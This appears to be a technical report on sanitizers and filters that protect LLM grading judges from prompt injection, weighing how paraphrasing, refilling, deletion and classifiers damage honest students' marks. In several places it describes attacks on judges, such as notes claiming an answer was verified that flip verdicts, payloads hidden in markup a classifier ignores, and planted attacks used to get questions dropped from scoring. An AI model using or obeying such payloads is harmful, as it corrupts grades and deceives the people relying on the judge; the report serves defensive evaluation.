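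The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell by between 0.15 and 0.35. The largest drop, from 0.73 to 0.37, was for papers from before 2016. British writers were especially hard to recognize. In the oldest group of papers, one classifier identified 56% of the British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterward. It still recognized most American authors but also labeled many other people's abstracts American. Utami and Sasano averaged over the three instructions, so a light proofread alone may lower the scores less. They inferred native languages from names and workplaces, so some labels are wrong, but those errors apply equally before and after the rewriting.

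Although nobody should lose marks for sounding Japanese or British, a language teacher has to grade articles and word order, and rewriting changes both.

Silent repair is the most serious of the four for a school because it gives marks to students who were wrong. In the seating example, the paraphraser replaces 54 with 56, and the judge sees a correct answer. Code is just as vulnerable. A model restating the earlier Python function, whose return statement is over-indented, may well write the usual, correct version because it has seen it many times.

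The judge can't detect the repair, and the students who benefited are unlikely to complain. A test on correct answers would not reveal the problem either, because they contain nothing to repair.

None of these studies measured how often paraphrasers repair wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who saw ChatGPT answer a prompt it was supposed to restate. Correcting a student's sum would be the same kind of unrequested help. Instructing the paraphraser to keep all mistakes may reduce the problem, but the model would still have to detect that its version differs from the student's.

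A school can have this problem without a paraphraser, because transcription can unintentionally sanitize a submission. Software that transcribes handwriting or speech often uses a language model to choose the most likely words. If a learner says "he go to school", the transcript may read "he goes to school", and a judge marking grammar won't see the mistake.

Added polish is harder to distinguish from a fair restatement. In the example about the farmers, the student listed three facts. The paraphrase turns them into an explanation and strengthens "less rain" to a drought. A history teacher who gives marks for explaining causes would give the student marks for an explanation the paraphraser added.

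In Kaneko's results, the AI reviewers tended to give attacked abstracts higher scores when the reviewing model had also written the paraphrase. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 and slight for Gemini 2.5. This suggests that an operator who paraphrases submissions should use different models to paraphrase and to judge.

When the judge compares two essays, the service should also treat both the same way. If it paraphrases only the essay that a detector has flagged, as the combined defense would to avoid paraphrasing every essay, the judge will compare a student's own prose with a language model's. The flagged essay could win because the paraphraser polished it, or lose because the paraphraser dropped a detail that remains in the other essay.

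## Removing or refilling suspicious passages

A paraphraser rewrites a whole essay to remove an attack that may be one sentence long. Other sanitizers remove or replace only the passages they flag and leave the rest as the student typed it, so how much an honest student loses depends on which of their passages look like attacks.

### Masking words and refilling them

Like paraphrasing, refilling comes from purification, a defense for image classifiers. An attacker changes a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the classifier misclassify it. The defender adds enough random noise to drown out these changes. A generative model trained to remove noise then reconstructs the picture, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. The attack survives if the defender adds too little noise, but too much erases fine details, and the model has to invent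 new ones.

Because words can't be slightly blurred in this way, text purifiers mask some of them instead, either at random or where a detector flags the text as suspicious. A language model then fills each gap with a word that fits the surrounding text. A purifier can also make several copies with different masks and combine the classifier's results on them.

Researchers have mostly tested this on classifiers that sort reviews into favorable and unfavorable, or news stories by topic. Accuracy on clean text tends to fall only a little, because a favorable review contains many favorable words and is still favorable after a model replaces a few. A short exam answer lacks this redundancy. If a purifier masks 30% of the words at random and the mark depends on five of them, the chance that none of the five is masked is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In the other 83% of cases, the student's mark depends on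 how well a model guesses the missing words.

### Why refilling favors common answers

Suppose a biology exam asks why a marathon runner collapsed after drinking several liters of water. A student correctly writes, "The runner collapsed from hyponatremia," which means too little sodium in the blood. The detector finds the last word improbable and masks it. The refilling model might then give these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

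| Word in the gap | Probability | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| dehydration | 0.46 | No |
| exhaustion | 0.31 | No |
| heatstroke | 0.12 | No |
| hyponatremia | 0.01 | Yes |
| any other word | 0.10 | No |

A purifier that always takes the most probable word writes "dehydration", which is nearly the opposite of what the student said. If it instead samples words according to their probabilities, it picks the right one one time in a hundred. With ten copies, the chance that at least one contains the right word is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, and the right word would still lose a majority vote.

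Masking hides the word the student wrote, which was the best evidence of what the student meant. The model can then only estimate what people usually write in such a sentence. The detector makes this worse by masking improbable words, which the model is least likely to restore.

Showing the question to the refilling model would raise the probability of "hyponatremia", but the model could then answer the question for the student. If a student had written some other rare word, such as "hypercalcemia", the sanitizer could replace it with the right answer.

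### Deleting what a model would obey

Deletion adds no words, so it can't introduce a made-up answer, but it still requires finding the payload. PISanitizer (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for long documents, finds instructions by getting a model to follow them.

The sanitizer gives the text to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tells it to do whatever the text says. The model generates a single token. PISanitizer then measures how much attention the model paid to each token of the text while producing it. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that weigh the text separately. For token $k$, PISanitizer averages the attention $a_k^{lh}$ over the $H$ heads of each layer $l$ and keeps the highest layer average:

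$$s_k = \max_l \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

It takes the maximum because only some layers react strongly to an instruction, and an average over all of them would dilute the signal.

An instruction usually spans several neighboring tokens, so PISanitizer next smooths the scores, finds the peaks and merges peaks within about ten tokens of each other. If the highest-scoring group exceeds a threshold, PISanitizer deletes it. It runs the whole procedure up to five times in case the text contains several payloads.

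An attacker faces a tradeoff because a payload that models follow more reliably also attracts more attention and is more likely to be deleted. An honest sentence that sounds like a firm order could attract attention in the same way.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six sets of 100 tasks based on research papers, Wikipedia articles, government reports, news and code. On clean documents, it deleted an average of 0.81 tokens, and scores stayed the same to two decimal places on all six sets. Some other sanitizers did much worse. In this table, the first three columns of numbers are scores out of 1 on clean documents, and the last is the share of attacks that succeeded on the question-answering task.

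| Sanitizer | Answering questions | Next line of code | Finding a paragraph | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 66% |
| PISanitizer | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1% |
| PromptArmor | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 53% |
| DataFilter | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 27% |
| PromptLocate | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 5% |

PromptArmor asks a language model to find and remove injected text. It did no harm to clean documents but missed most of the attacks. DataFilter is a model trained to filter out injected instructions, mainly in shorter texts, which puts it at a disadvantage on long documents. PromptLocate cuts text only after a detector has flagged the document. In a separate test, that detector flagged every clean document, which explains why PromptLocate deleted so much legitimate text.

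The damage depends heavily on what the reader has to do. In the paragraph task, the model gets thirty paragraphs and a summary, and has to say which paragraph the summary describes. DataFilter and PromptLocate reduced the score on this task by about 0.7, but reduced the score for summarizing a government report by only 0.03 and 0.05. The tasks are scored differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model can still summarize a report well without almost any single passage. Marking a proof is more like finding the paragraph, because losing one passage can change the verdict.

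PISanitizer was less precise on attacked documents. About a fifth of the tokens it deleted from them were legitimate text. On the code task, the score after sanitizing an attacked file was typically 0.37, compared with 0.42 for a clean one. Geng and colleagues suspect that some of the deleted legitimate tokens mattered. A student who plants a payload in a program might therefore lose a working line along with it, and the program would get the wrong mark.

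The result on clean documents also depends on Geng and colleagues' stated assumption that the text to be cleaned normally contains no instructions. This is reasonable for news and Wikipedia, but less so for student work, because schools sometimes ask students to write instructions.

### Why influence is a poor guide for a judge

Geng and colleagues also tried giving the sanitizing model the real task of answering a question, instead of telling it to follow any instructions. The score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The model attended to the passages it needed for the answer, and PISanitizer deleted them.

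A judge would have the same problem with any sanitizer that looks for influential text. CausalArmor, which Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, designed for AI agents, measures influence directly. Before an agent does something risky, such as sending a message, CausalArmor removes one piece $X$ of the context $C$ at a time and measures how much less likely the action $Y$ becomes:

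$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Kim and colleagues' sanitizer cleans a passage only if the passage influenced the agent's action more than the user's request did, or nearly as much. They designed it this way to avoid what they call the over-defense dilemma, in which an always-on sanitizer makes agents slower and less effective on honest tasks. They report that agents using their sanitizer performed almost as well on honest tasks as agents without a defense.

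The comparison makes sense for an agent because a web page shouldn't determine where the user's money goes, but a student's answer should determine the student's mark. Removing the line that completes a proof could turn a YES into a NO, and so could removing a sentence that claims a teacher has approved the answer. An operator therefore can't tell from a large $\Delta_X$ which of them is the payload.

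### Deleting sentences that don't fit the task

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, a sanitizer that looks for sentences that conflict with the operator's instruction. SONAR uses a natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model generates no text, so a payload can't make it carry out an order.

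SONAR works in five steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences and compares each one with the operator's instruction, such as "Grade this essay." The fit $a_i$ is the probability that the instruction implies sentence $i$ minus the probability that it contradicts it. The conflict $c_i$ is the probability that the sentence contradicts the instruction.
2. It combines these into a suspicion score, $q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for that text. It marks every sentence whose $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If there is none, it marks the sentence with the highest score. It also marks any sentence that the model rates as at least 50% likely to be an instruction or command.
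3. It adds neighboring sentences that fit the instruction unusually badly, along with any sentences in between.
4. It adds sentences up to two steps away that are strongly linked to a marked one by implication. A separate check looks for phrases that pretend the task is finished and may cut what follows them.
5. It deletes everything it has marked. If that would leave nothing, it keeps the least suspicious sentence.

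Comparing each sentence with the rest of the text helps SONAR catch a mild payload in a calm document, where a fixed threshold might miss it. But some sentence always has the highest score, even if the text contains no payload. SONAR always deletes exactly one sentence from a two-sentence answer. In a text of three sentences or fewer, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so unless a sentence looks like a command, SONAR deletes the least fitting one and perhaps its neighbors.

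Datta and colleagues measured how much losing one sentence affects responses to clean inputs, using 208 inputs that averaged only 2.2 sentences. They tested five models and had another language model score how well each response addressed the task. Scores fell by 2.5 to 5.5 points out of 100. The five drops average 4.1 points, though the paper gives 4.3. They conclude that losing one sentence doesn't destroy the context a model needs.

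That conclusion doesn't carry over to grading, because the score measured staying on task. Datta and colleagues deliberately kept it separate from whether the response was factually correct. A judge that receives half of an answer and grades that half carefully has stayed on task but may have given the wrong mark.

Datta and colleagues also switched off parts of SONAR to see what each contributed. Without the check for commands, scores on attacked inputs rose by 3 to 6 points, while the attack success rate rose by no more than 2 points. The check was therefore probably removing useful text as well as payloads. They acknowledge that SONAR also deletes too much from code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences.

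### What retention leaves out

A common measure of collateral damage is retention, the share of clean text that survives the sanitizer. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) reports retention alongside a measure of security. The researchers studied models that write questions about a document and then answer them, to produce training data for another model. They inserted a passage that read like an instruction, such as an order to refuse or to reply with an exact phrase, into the middle of each excerpt. The security measure, compliance, is the share of answers that followed the inserted passage instead of the task.

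The averages cover seventeen kinds of inserted passage and six models:

| Filter | Compliance | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Keyword rules | 12.6% | 100.0% |

The keyword rules drop any sentence or paragraph that contains typical override phrases or resembles a policy statement. The classifier scores each segment and removes those it labels as injected. Alimaskina and colleagues think the classifier probably mislabeled technical text as attacks, but they didn't examine the deleted passages to confirm this.

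The simple rules did best on both measures, but a school should be careful about copying them. The test documents were research papers and clinical records, which rarely tell the reader to ignore anything. Essays about prompt injection would trigger the rules constantly. The inserted passages were also fairly blatant, and the rules would miss one that avoided the keywords.

Retention is easy to compute because it needs no marked answers, and a very low figure is a clear warning. A high figure is less reassuring, because long texts dominate the result if a service pools all its characters. For example, ten essays of 5,000 characters and a hundred short answers of 10 characters total 51,000 characters. A sanitizer that deletes every short answer and leaves the essays alone still has a retention of 98%.

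An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An average retention of 93% could mean that every student loses a few unimportant words, or that seven students in every hundred lose their entire answer and the rest lose nothing. Reporting the lowest retention for any submission would reveal the second case.

Neither figure shows whether the sentence that should decide the evaluator's judgment survived. Deleting one sentence from a proof of twenty equally long sentences gives a retention of 95%, whether that sentence was a remark about the theorem's history or the assumption on which everything else depends. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanitizer that deletes individual tokens, which should remove less honest text. But one of those tokens can be the word "not", and deleting it can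 reverse a claim while barely changing retention.

A sanitizer that retains 95% of a text can have more than a 5% chance of losing the sentence that decides the mark. These sanitizers select sentences that sound like instructions, and in some subjects those are the deciding sentences. The chance would be 5% only if the sanitizer selected equally long sentences at random.

### Honest text that gives orders

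Students have many good reasons to write in the imperative. These invented examples would all be normal in a school:

| Submission | Line that could look like an attack | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Do not open the oven for the first twenty minutes. | The cake fails, and so does the student |
| Proof by cases | Assume that *n* is even. | A claim about even numbers becomes a claim about all numbers |
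| Physics derivation | Ignore the second term, which tends to zero. | The next line no longer follows |
| Exercise in writing prompts | You are a strict editor. Reply only with corrections. | The judge receives little or nothing |
| Security report | The email said, "Forward this to all staff." | The main finding disappears |

Each sanitizer could fail on these examples for a different reason. SONAR uses a model to judge whether each sentence is an instruction or command, and a recipe is made up largely of instructions. PISanitizer prompts its model to follow whatever instructions the text contains, so the recipe could trigger it too. Zhong and colleagues point out that many classifiers wrongly flag harmless text because they depend on patterns from known attacks, such as the word "ignore". Such a classifier could flag the physics derivation, which contains that word.

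None of these studies measured how often this happens in student work. Geng and colleagues' clean documents probably contained few instructions, so the nearly perfect result on them is weak evidence about recipes.

An operator could target only instructions addressed to the grader, which recipes rarely contain. This would preserve the first four examples in the table, but not a security report that quotes an attack on a grader, because the quotation can match a real attack word for word. Only the surrounding text shows that the student is describing the instruction rather than giving it, and a sanitizer that examines each sentence separately would miss that.

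A narrower target also lets more payloads through, including some that contain no instruction. In one test, Subramanian added to wrong answers a claim that the writer had checked every step against the official solution. This claim reversed 25.3% of the correct verdicts that Kev-4B, a small judge, gave when it scored answers one at a time. Honest students also make such claims, and some of them have checked their work.

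### When the payload is evidence

Even a sanitizer that deleted only payloads would remove evidence about the submissions that contained them. As described earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when Subramanian added a note to each wrong answer saying it had been verified.

The gain came from pairs that Haiku had been getting wrong. The note reversed 2.3% of Haiku's correct verdicts, which lowered its accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points. Since accuracy still rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, the note must have corrected about 15 of the 25.4 percentage points of wrong verdicts, or roughly six in ten. A sanitizer that removed every note perfectly would have returned Haiku's accuracy to 74.6%.

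Subramanian had told the judges to ignore any claims about grading inside the answers. A judge that fully ignored the note would have scored the same with or without it, so Haiku's improvement also suggests that the note affected its judgment, although in a helpful direction.

Besides the four large language models, Subramanian tested fourteen decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The note reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts of each of five decision models, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for each of the other nine, so deleting the note was important for those nine.

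Small size explains only part of this. Within one family of decision models, the share of reversed verdicts rose from 23% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest. Accuracy on honest answers did not predict how often the note would reverse a model's verdicts either. A model called Jev 1.14 beat Haiku by 12 points on one standard test without notes, but the note reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts, ten times Haiku's rate. An operator therefore has to test each judge to learn whether deleting such notes would help or hurt it.

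The experiment can't show whether Haiku's suspicion was fair, because no correct answer carried a note. In a real class, some students with correct answers would also add a note, perhaps out of nervousness or on a friend's advice. Suppose 60 of 100 students answer correctly, and 4 of those 60 add a note, as do 8 of the other 40. Two thirds of the answers with notes are then wrong, so a note is evidence of a wrong answer. But a judge that rejects every answer with a note will also fail four students who solved the problem.

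To find out whether a judge penalizes correct answers that contain the note, someone would have to attach the same note to correct answers and see how many the judge then rejects. If it does penalize them, deleting the note before grading gives fairer marks for mathematics, even if the judge becomes less accurate on wrong answers.

The school will probably want to deal with cheating separately from whether the answer is right, but it can't if the sanitizer deletes the note and keeps no record. The student gets an ordinary mark, learns that the attempt had no consequences and can try a different wording next time. Refilling hides the attempt even better because it leaves no visible gap.

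*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a sanitizer for agents that handle email and payments, which protects the model reading the text while keeping the evidence. It replaces passages that match its rules for injected instructions with a neutral placeholder and stores what it removed. If the agent then tries to send money to an account named in the removed text, the system refuses without consulting a second model that can overrule some other refusals.

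A grading service could keep the deleted passages, as it could with cleaned characters. A teacher would quickly see whether a deleted passage was a message to the grader or a line from a recipe. The placeholder would also show the judge that something is missing, so that a gap in a proof doesn't look like the student's mistake. But a judge as suspicious as Haiku might hold the placeholder against the student, so an operator should test that too.

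## Rejecting the whole submission

A filter that accepts or rejects whole submissions doesn't alter the text, so the judge reads either exactly what the student wrote or nothing. A mistaken rejection removes an honest student's whole answer, whereas deleting a passage might remove only one line of working.

### Perplexity filters

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

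$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The model gives the tokens in gibberish very low probabilities, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. A perplexity filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Because the formula averages over tokens, one unexpected word matters more in a short answer. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.5 except one technical term, which has a probability of 0.001. The term raises the perplexity from 2 to 2.3 in a 40-token answer and from 2 to 9.5 in a four-token answer. A threshold that works for essays could therefore block correct one-line answers.

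Averaging also lets an attacker hide a short string in a long essay. A windowed filter deals with this by computing the perplexity of each short stretch of text and blocking the submission if any stretch exceeds the threshold. But then one odd formula is enough to block a legitimate essay.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions in 2023 on five chatbots, using windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without attack strings. The windowed filter caught every request with an attack string but also blocked an average of 8.9% of honest instructions, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which chatbot's probabilities it used. They considered it untenable to lose about one honest request in ten. They also note that grammar mistakes raise perplexity, so a school's filter would probably block more work by students who make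 many of them.

An attacker can search for strings with low perplexity, but this made the attack weaker. At the strongest setting that still worked, only about 20% of the strings got past the windowed filter. This test didn't cover the everyday words that Li, Wu and Liu used to turn a judge's NO into a YES. Those words have low perplexity, so they shouldn't trigger the filter.

### Why most blocked submissions are honest

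Suppose a grading service receives 10,000 submissions, 100 of them (1%) attacks, and its filter blocks every attack. If it also blocks 8.87% of the 9,900 honest submissions, as the windowed filter did on average, that is another 878 blocked. Only about one in ten blocked submissions is then an attack, so a teacher who treated a block as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of submissions that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks the filter catches and $f$ the share of honest submissions it blocks, then

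$$\text{share of blocked submissions that are attacks} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table assumes that the filter catches every attack, so $d = 1$:

| Attacks among 10,000 | Honest submissions blocked | Share of blocked submissions that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 878 (8.87%) | 10% |
| 10 | 886 (8.87%) | 1% |
| 100 | 99 (1%) | 50% |
| 100 | 10 (0.1%) | 91% |

When attacks are rare, the result depends mostly on $f$. Even if a filter blocked only 1% of honest submissions, half the submissions it blocked would still be honest.

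### Filters tested on what judges read

Li, Xu and colleagues tested three filters on answers written for an LLM judge, with and without fifteen kinds of attack. The third filter was a language model asked to detect attacks. The percentages are averages over the attacks, and the last column is calculated from the recall and precision they report.

| Filter | Correct decisions | Attacked answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
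|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.4% | 53% | 17 of 30 |
| Windowed perplexity | 51.2% | 62% | 18 of 30 |
| Language model | 65.7% | 65% | 10 of 30 |

Half the answers in each test were attacks, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The simple perplexity filter flagged honest answers slightly more often than attacked ones. The windowed filter caught every string made by the type of automated search that Jain and colleagues had used, but neither perplexity filter caught any attack that added a long suffix.

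Thirty honest answers is a small sample, and different thresholds would have given different rates. But at these rates, in the example of 10,000 submissions, the language model would catch 65 of the 100 attacks and block 3,300 honest submissions, so only about one in fifty blocked submissions would be an attack.

### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often single words cause false alarms. They looked for words, such as "ignore", that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise discarded the irrelevant ones. The language model then wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

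One widely used classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. Each of the four open-source classifiers that Li and Liu tested flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts.

Li and Liu then trained their own classifier, InjecGuard. They fed it single tokens to see which ones it treated as attacks, then trained it again with harmless texts containing those tokens. The retrained classifier did much better on NotInject than the earlier open-source classifiers.

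That improvement did not carry over to other kinds of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on text that software tools return to AI agents, such as bank records and calendar entries. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without inserting any attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. PIGuard, one of the detectors, gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input. It flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, including a message that said only that a password had been updated.

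| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

The last two rows show that a detector can catch many attacks with few false alarms. But even if Horizon-Labs worked as well on student submissions, at a 1% false-alarm rate it would block 99 honest submissions among 10,000 to catch 82 attacks.

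A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text was a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails. A detector's results on attacks can mislead too. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a third benchmark, BIPIA, but Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's training data. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble the ones they were trained on. None of these inputs were exam answers, so a school would have to test a detector on its own students' work.

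General safety classifiers, which look for harmful content, can raise fewer false alarms on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged at most 2.7% of the texts in any of the three groups, while Granite flagged 1.8% of texts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. A low rate may only mean that the classifier is not very sensitive to injections. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that Llama Guard 3-1B caught 42% of injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%, much less than in Liu's test.

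### Which honest submissions get blocked

Writing about security is the clearest example of harmless text that classifiers flag. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as software vulnerabilities and the design of AI safeguards. ProtectAI's injection classifier flagged 22% of them, and another, DeBERTa-PI, flagged 80%.

Shire and Kim also trained three classifiers of their own. The best one flagged 1.2% of harmless text in an ordinary test but 38% of the security prompts. In one training run, it gave 32% of these prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would not have helped. They tried every threshold for each classifier, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above in the ordinary test while flagging at most 10% of the security prompts from public sources.

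Even a simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 23% of the security prompts, though it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Shire and Kim chose the security prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't predict what would happen across a whole school. But students in a computer security course could write a lot of similar text.

They also tested two of their simpler classifiers on harmless text from four professional fields:

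| Field | DistilBERT | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Code | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The legal texts came from the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's rate on them varied widely between training runs, so 25% is only a rough estimate. The low rates for medicine and code show that specialist vocabulary alone doesn't always trigger these classifiers.

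Technical documents can be blocked because of their format. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of software README files, many of them full of HTML tables, badges and links, but only 5.6% after Liu removed this markup. Instruction-like language can also get a document blocked. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a multi-layer defense had a false-positive rate of 5.7%, mostly on text such as documentation describing system commands.

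If a service runs the classifier on a copy without markup but gives the judge the original, a student could hide a payload in the markup, where the classifier wouldn't see it.

### When the provider stops the judge

A service that never installed a filter may still be subject to one, because companies that provide language models often screen requests and replies. If this screening blocks the request to the judge or its reply, the submission gets no verdict.

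Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) discovered this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* while evaluating Portuguese language models with Claude as the judge. On two of their six safety items, the call to the judge always ended in a refusal, whatever answer it was supposed to score. The provider returned each refusal as a normal, successful response, so it didn't register as an error. The software averaged the other four scores and reported the result as the safety score. Menezes and colleagues found the same problem in all eight of their earlier reports that used this test.

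Every model lost the same two items, so the models could still be compared fairly on the other four. But the safety score no longer covered everything it was supposed to. The reports now show how many items each average includes and how often the judge refused.

A school could have the same problem with a question about a sensitive subject. The judge's prompt contains both the question and the answer, so the question alone might stop the judge from grading any student in the class.

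In *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a provider's filter blocked models that were being tested, rather than a judge. The benchmark has 600 logic puzzles, most hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. The filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model scored 0.023 out of 1 over all 600, but between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that answered all 600, scored 0.68.

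The blocking also depended on notation. Claude Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but only 56 of the other 480. Eisner argues that any benchmark that scores refusals as failures partly measures which models' filters let its questions through. The report therefore presents the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds.

### What happens to the marks

A service that scores a blocked submission as zero treats it as if it were entirely wrong. If the service drops the submission instead, the student gets no mark, and the class average covers only the submissions that were not blocked.

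Suppose 80 students write history essays with an average mark of 60 out of 100, and 20 write computer security essays with an average of 80. The filter blocks no history essays and ten of the security essays, which also average 80.

| Average | No blocking | Blocked essays dropped | Blocked essays scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security essays | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| All essays | 64 | 62.2 | 56 |

Dropping the essays lowers the overall average because security essays had higher marks and now make up a smaller share. The average for security essays stays accurate only because the blocked essays were typical. If the best security essays quote real attacks, the filter may block the ten that deserve 90 and pass the ten that deserve 70. The security average would then fall from 80 to 70, and the overall average to 61.1.

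The error from dropping submissions is

$$m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{all}} = b\,(m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{blocked}})$$

where $b$ is the share of submissions blocked and each $m$ is the average mark that group deserves. Dropping does no harm to the average if the blocked submissions are as good as the rest, and little harm if there are few of them. Scoring them as zero always lowers the average by $b \times m_{\text{blocked}}$, unless they deserved zero anyway.

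The service doesn't know $m_{\text{blocked}}$, but it can work out the range of possible averages. In the first case, it knows the marks of 90 essays, and the other ten deserve between 0 and 100 each, so the true average must be between 56 and 66.

A few missing scores often make little difference. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of clinical knowledge, left out a few replies that its software couldn't read. Counting three of these as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), missing scores were concentrated in certain judges and criteria, and for one judge in longer prompts, but they changed no judge's average on any criterion by more than 0.015. Unreadable output caused these gaps, but blocked submissions would affect an average in the same way.

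Dropping blocked answers from the score also gives people a reason to get blocked. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a scoring program that skipped missing answers. A file with all 285 correct answers scored 1. Leaving one answer out kept the score at 1, but answering that question wrongly lowered it to 284/285. If an exam skipped blocked answers in the same way, a student who didn't know an answer could paste in an obvious attack so that the question wouldn't count.

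Counting a block as a verdict makes sense only if the filter and the judge assess the same thing. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests how well language models recognize harmful prompts, and it counts a provider's block as a verdict of "harmful". This is reasonable because the provider's filter also checks whether the text is harmful. But a block is not evidence of whether a student solved an equation.

Sending blocked submissions to a teacher avoids these errors, but with the windowed filter in the earlier example, the teacher would have to read 878 honest submissions along with the 100 attacks.

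## Measuring what a sanitizer deletes

Most of the damage described so far leaves no record, so an operator can find it only by judging the same submissions with and without the sanitizer. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Collect submissions with known true verdicts, including plenty of right answers in rare forms.
2. Judge each submission in four conditions: honest or attacked, original or sanitized.
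3. Count the verdicts that change, separately for good and bad submissions.
4. Judge the unchanged text twice, and subtract the changes that happen anyway.
5. Plant known details in submissions and count how many survive.
6. Test again with attackers who know how the sanitizer works.

### Collecting the submissions

Suppose the grading service marks 10,000 submissions, 6,000 of them correct. Among the correct answers, 150 are odd, meaning they are written in a rare form, such as 10² with a typed superscript or "one half" in words. After the service adds a sanitizer, the judge rejects 60 of the odd answers and 30 of the ordinary correct ones, all of which it had accepted before.

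| Group | Submissions | Newly rejected | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but correct | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Ordinary correct | 5,850 | 30 | 0.5% |
| All submissions | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, which many operators would accept. But 40% of the odd correct answers now get no marks, and a student who always writes in a form the sanitizer affects could lose marks repeatedly.

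A random sample would probably miss this. Among 500 submissions, seven or eight would be odd correct answers, and the sanitizer would spoil about three of them. The operator therefore has to add such answers on purpose, and complaints that teachers upheld are a good source. The operator can also rewrite reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, as Xin did to test answer-matching rules, but these rewrites will contain only the oddities that the operator thought of.

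The collection needs wrong answers too. Some should contain a mistake that a paraphraser might correct, such as 7 × 8 = 54. Others should differ from a right answer in one small detail, such as 102 instead of 10².

A person should supply the true verdicts, because the judge's own verdicts would hide its mistakes. Existing labels also need checking. In one prepared test set from the DetectRL corpus, Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labeled as human were machine-written. They confirmed this by matching the texts to the original files.

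### Judging in four conditions

The operator makes an attacked copy of every submission by adding a payload, then sanitizes both the honest and the attacked version. The judge marks all four texts. These invented results show the share of submissions that receive a YES:

| Submissions | Original | Sanitized |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 95% | 89% |
| Honest and wrong | 4% | 6% |
| Attacked and correct | 97% | 85% |
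| Attacked and wrong | 50% | 10% |

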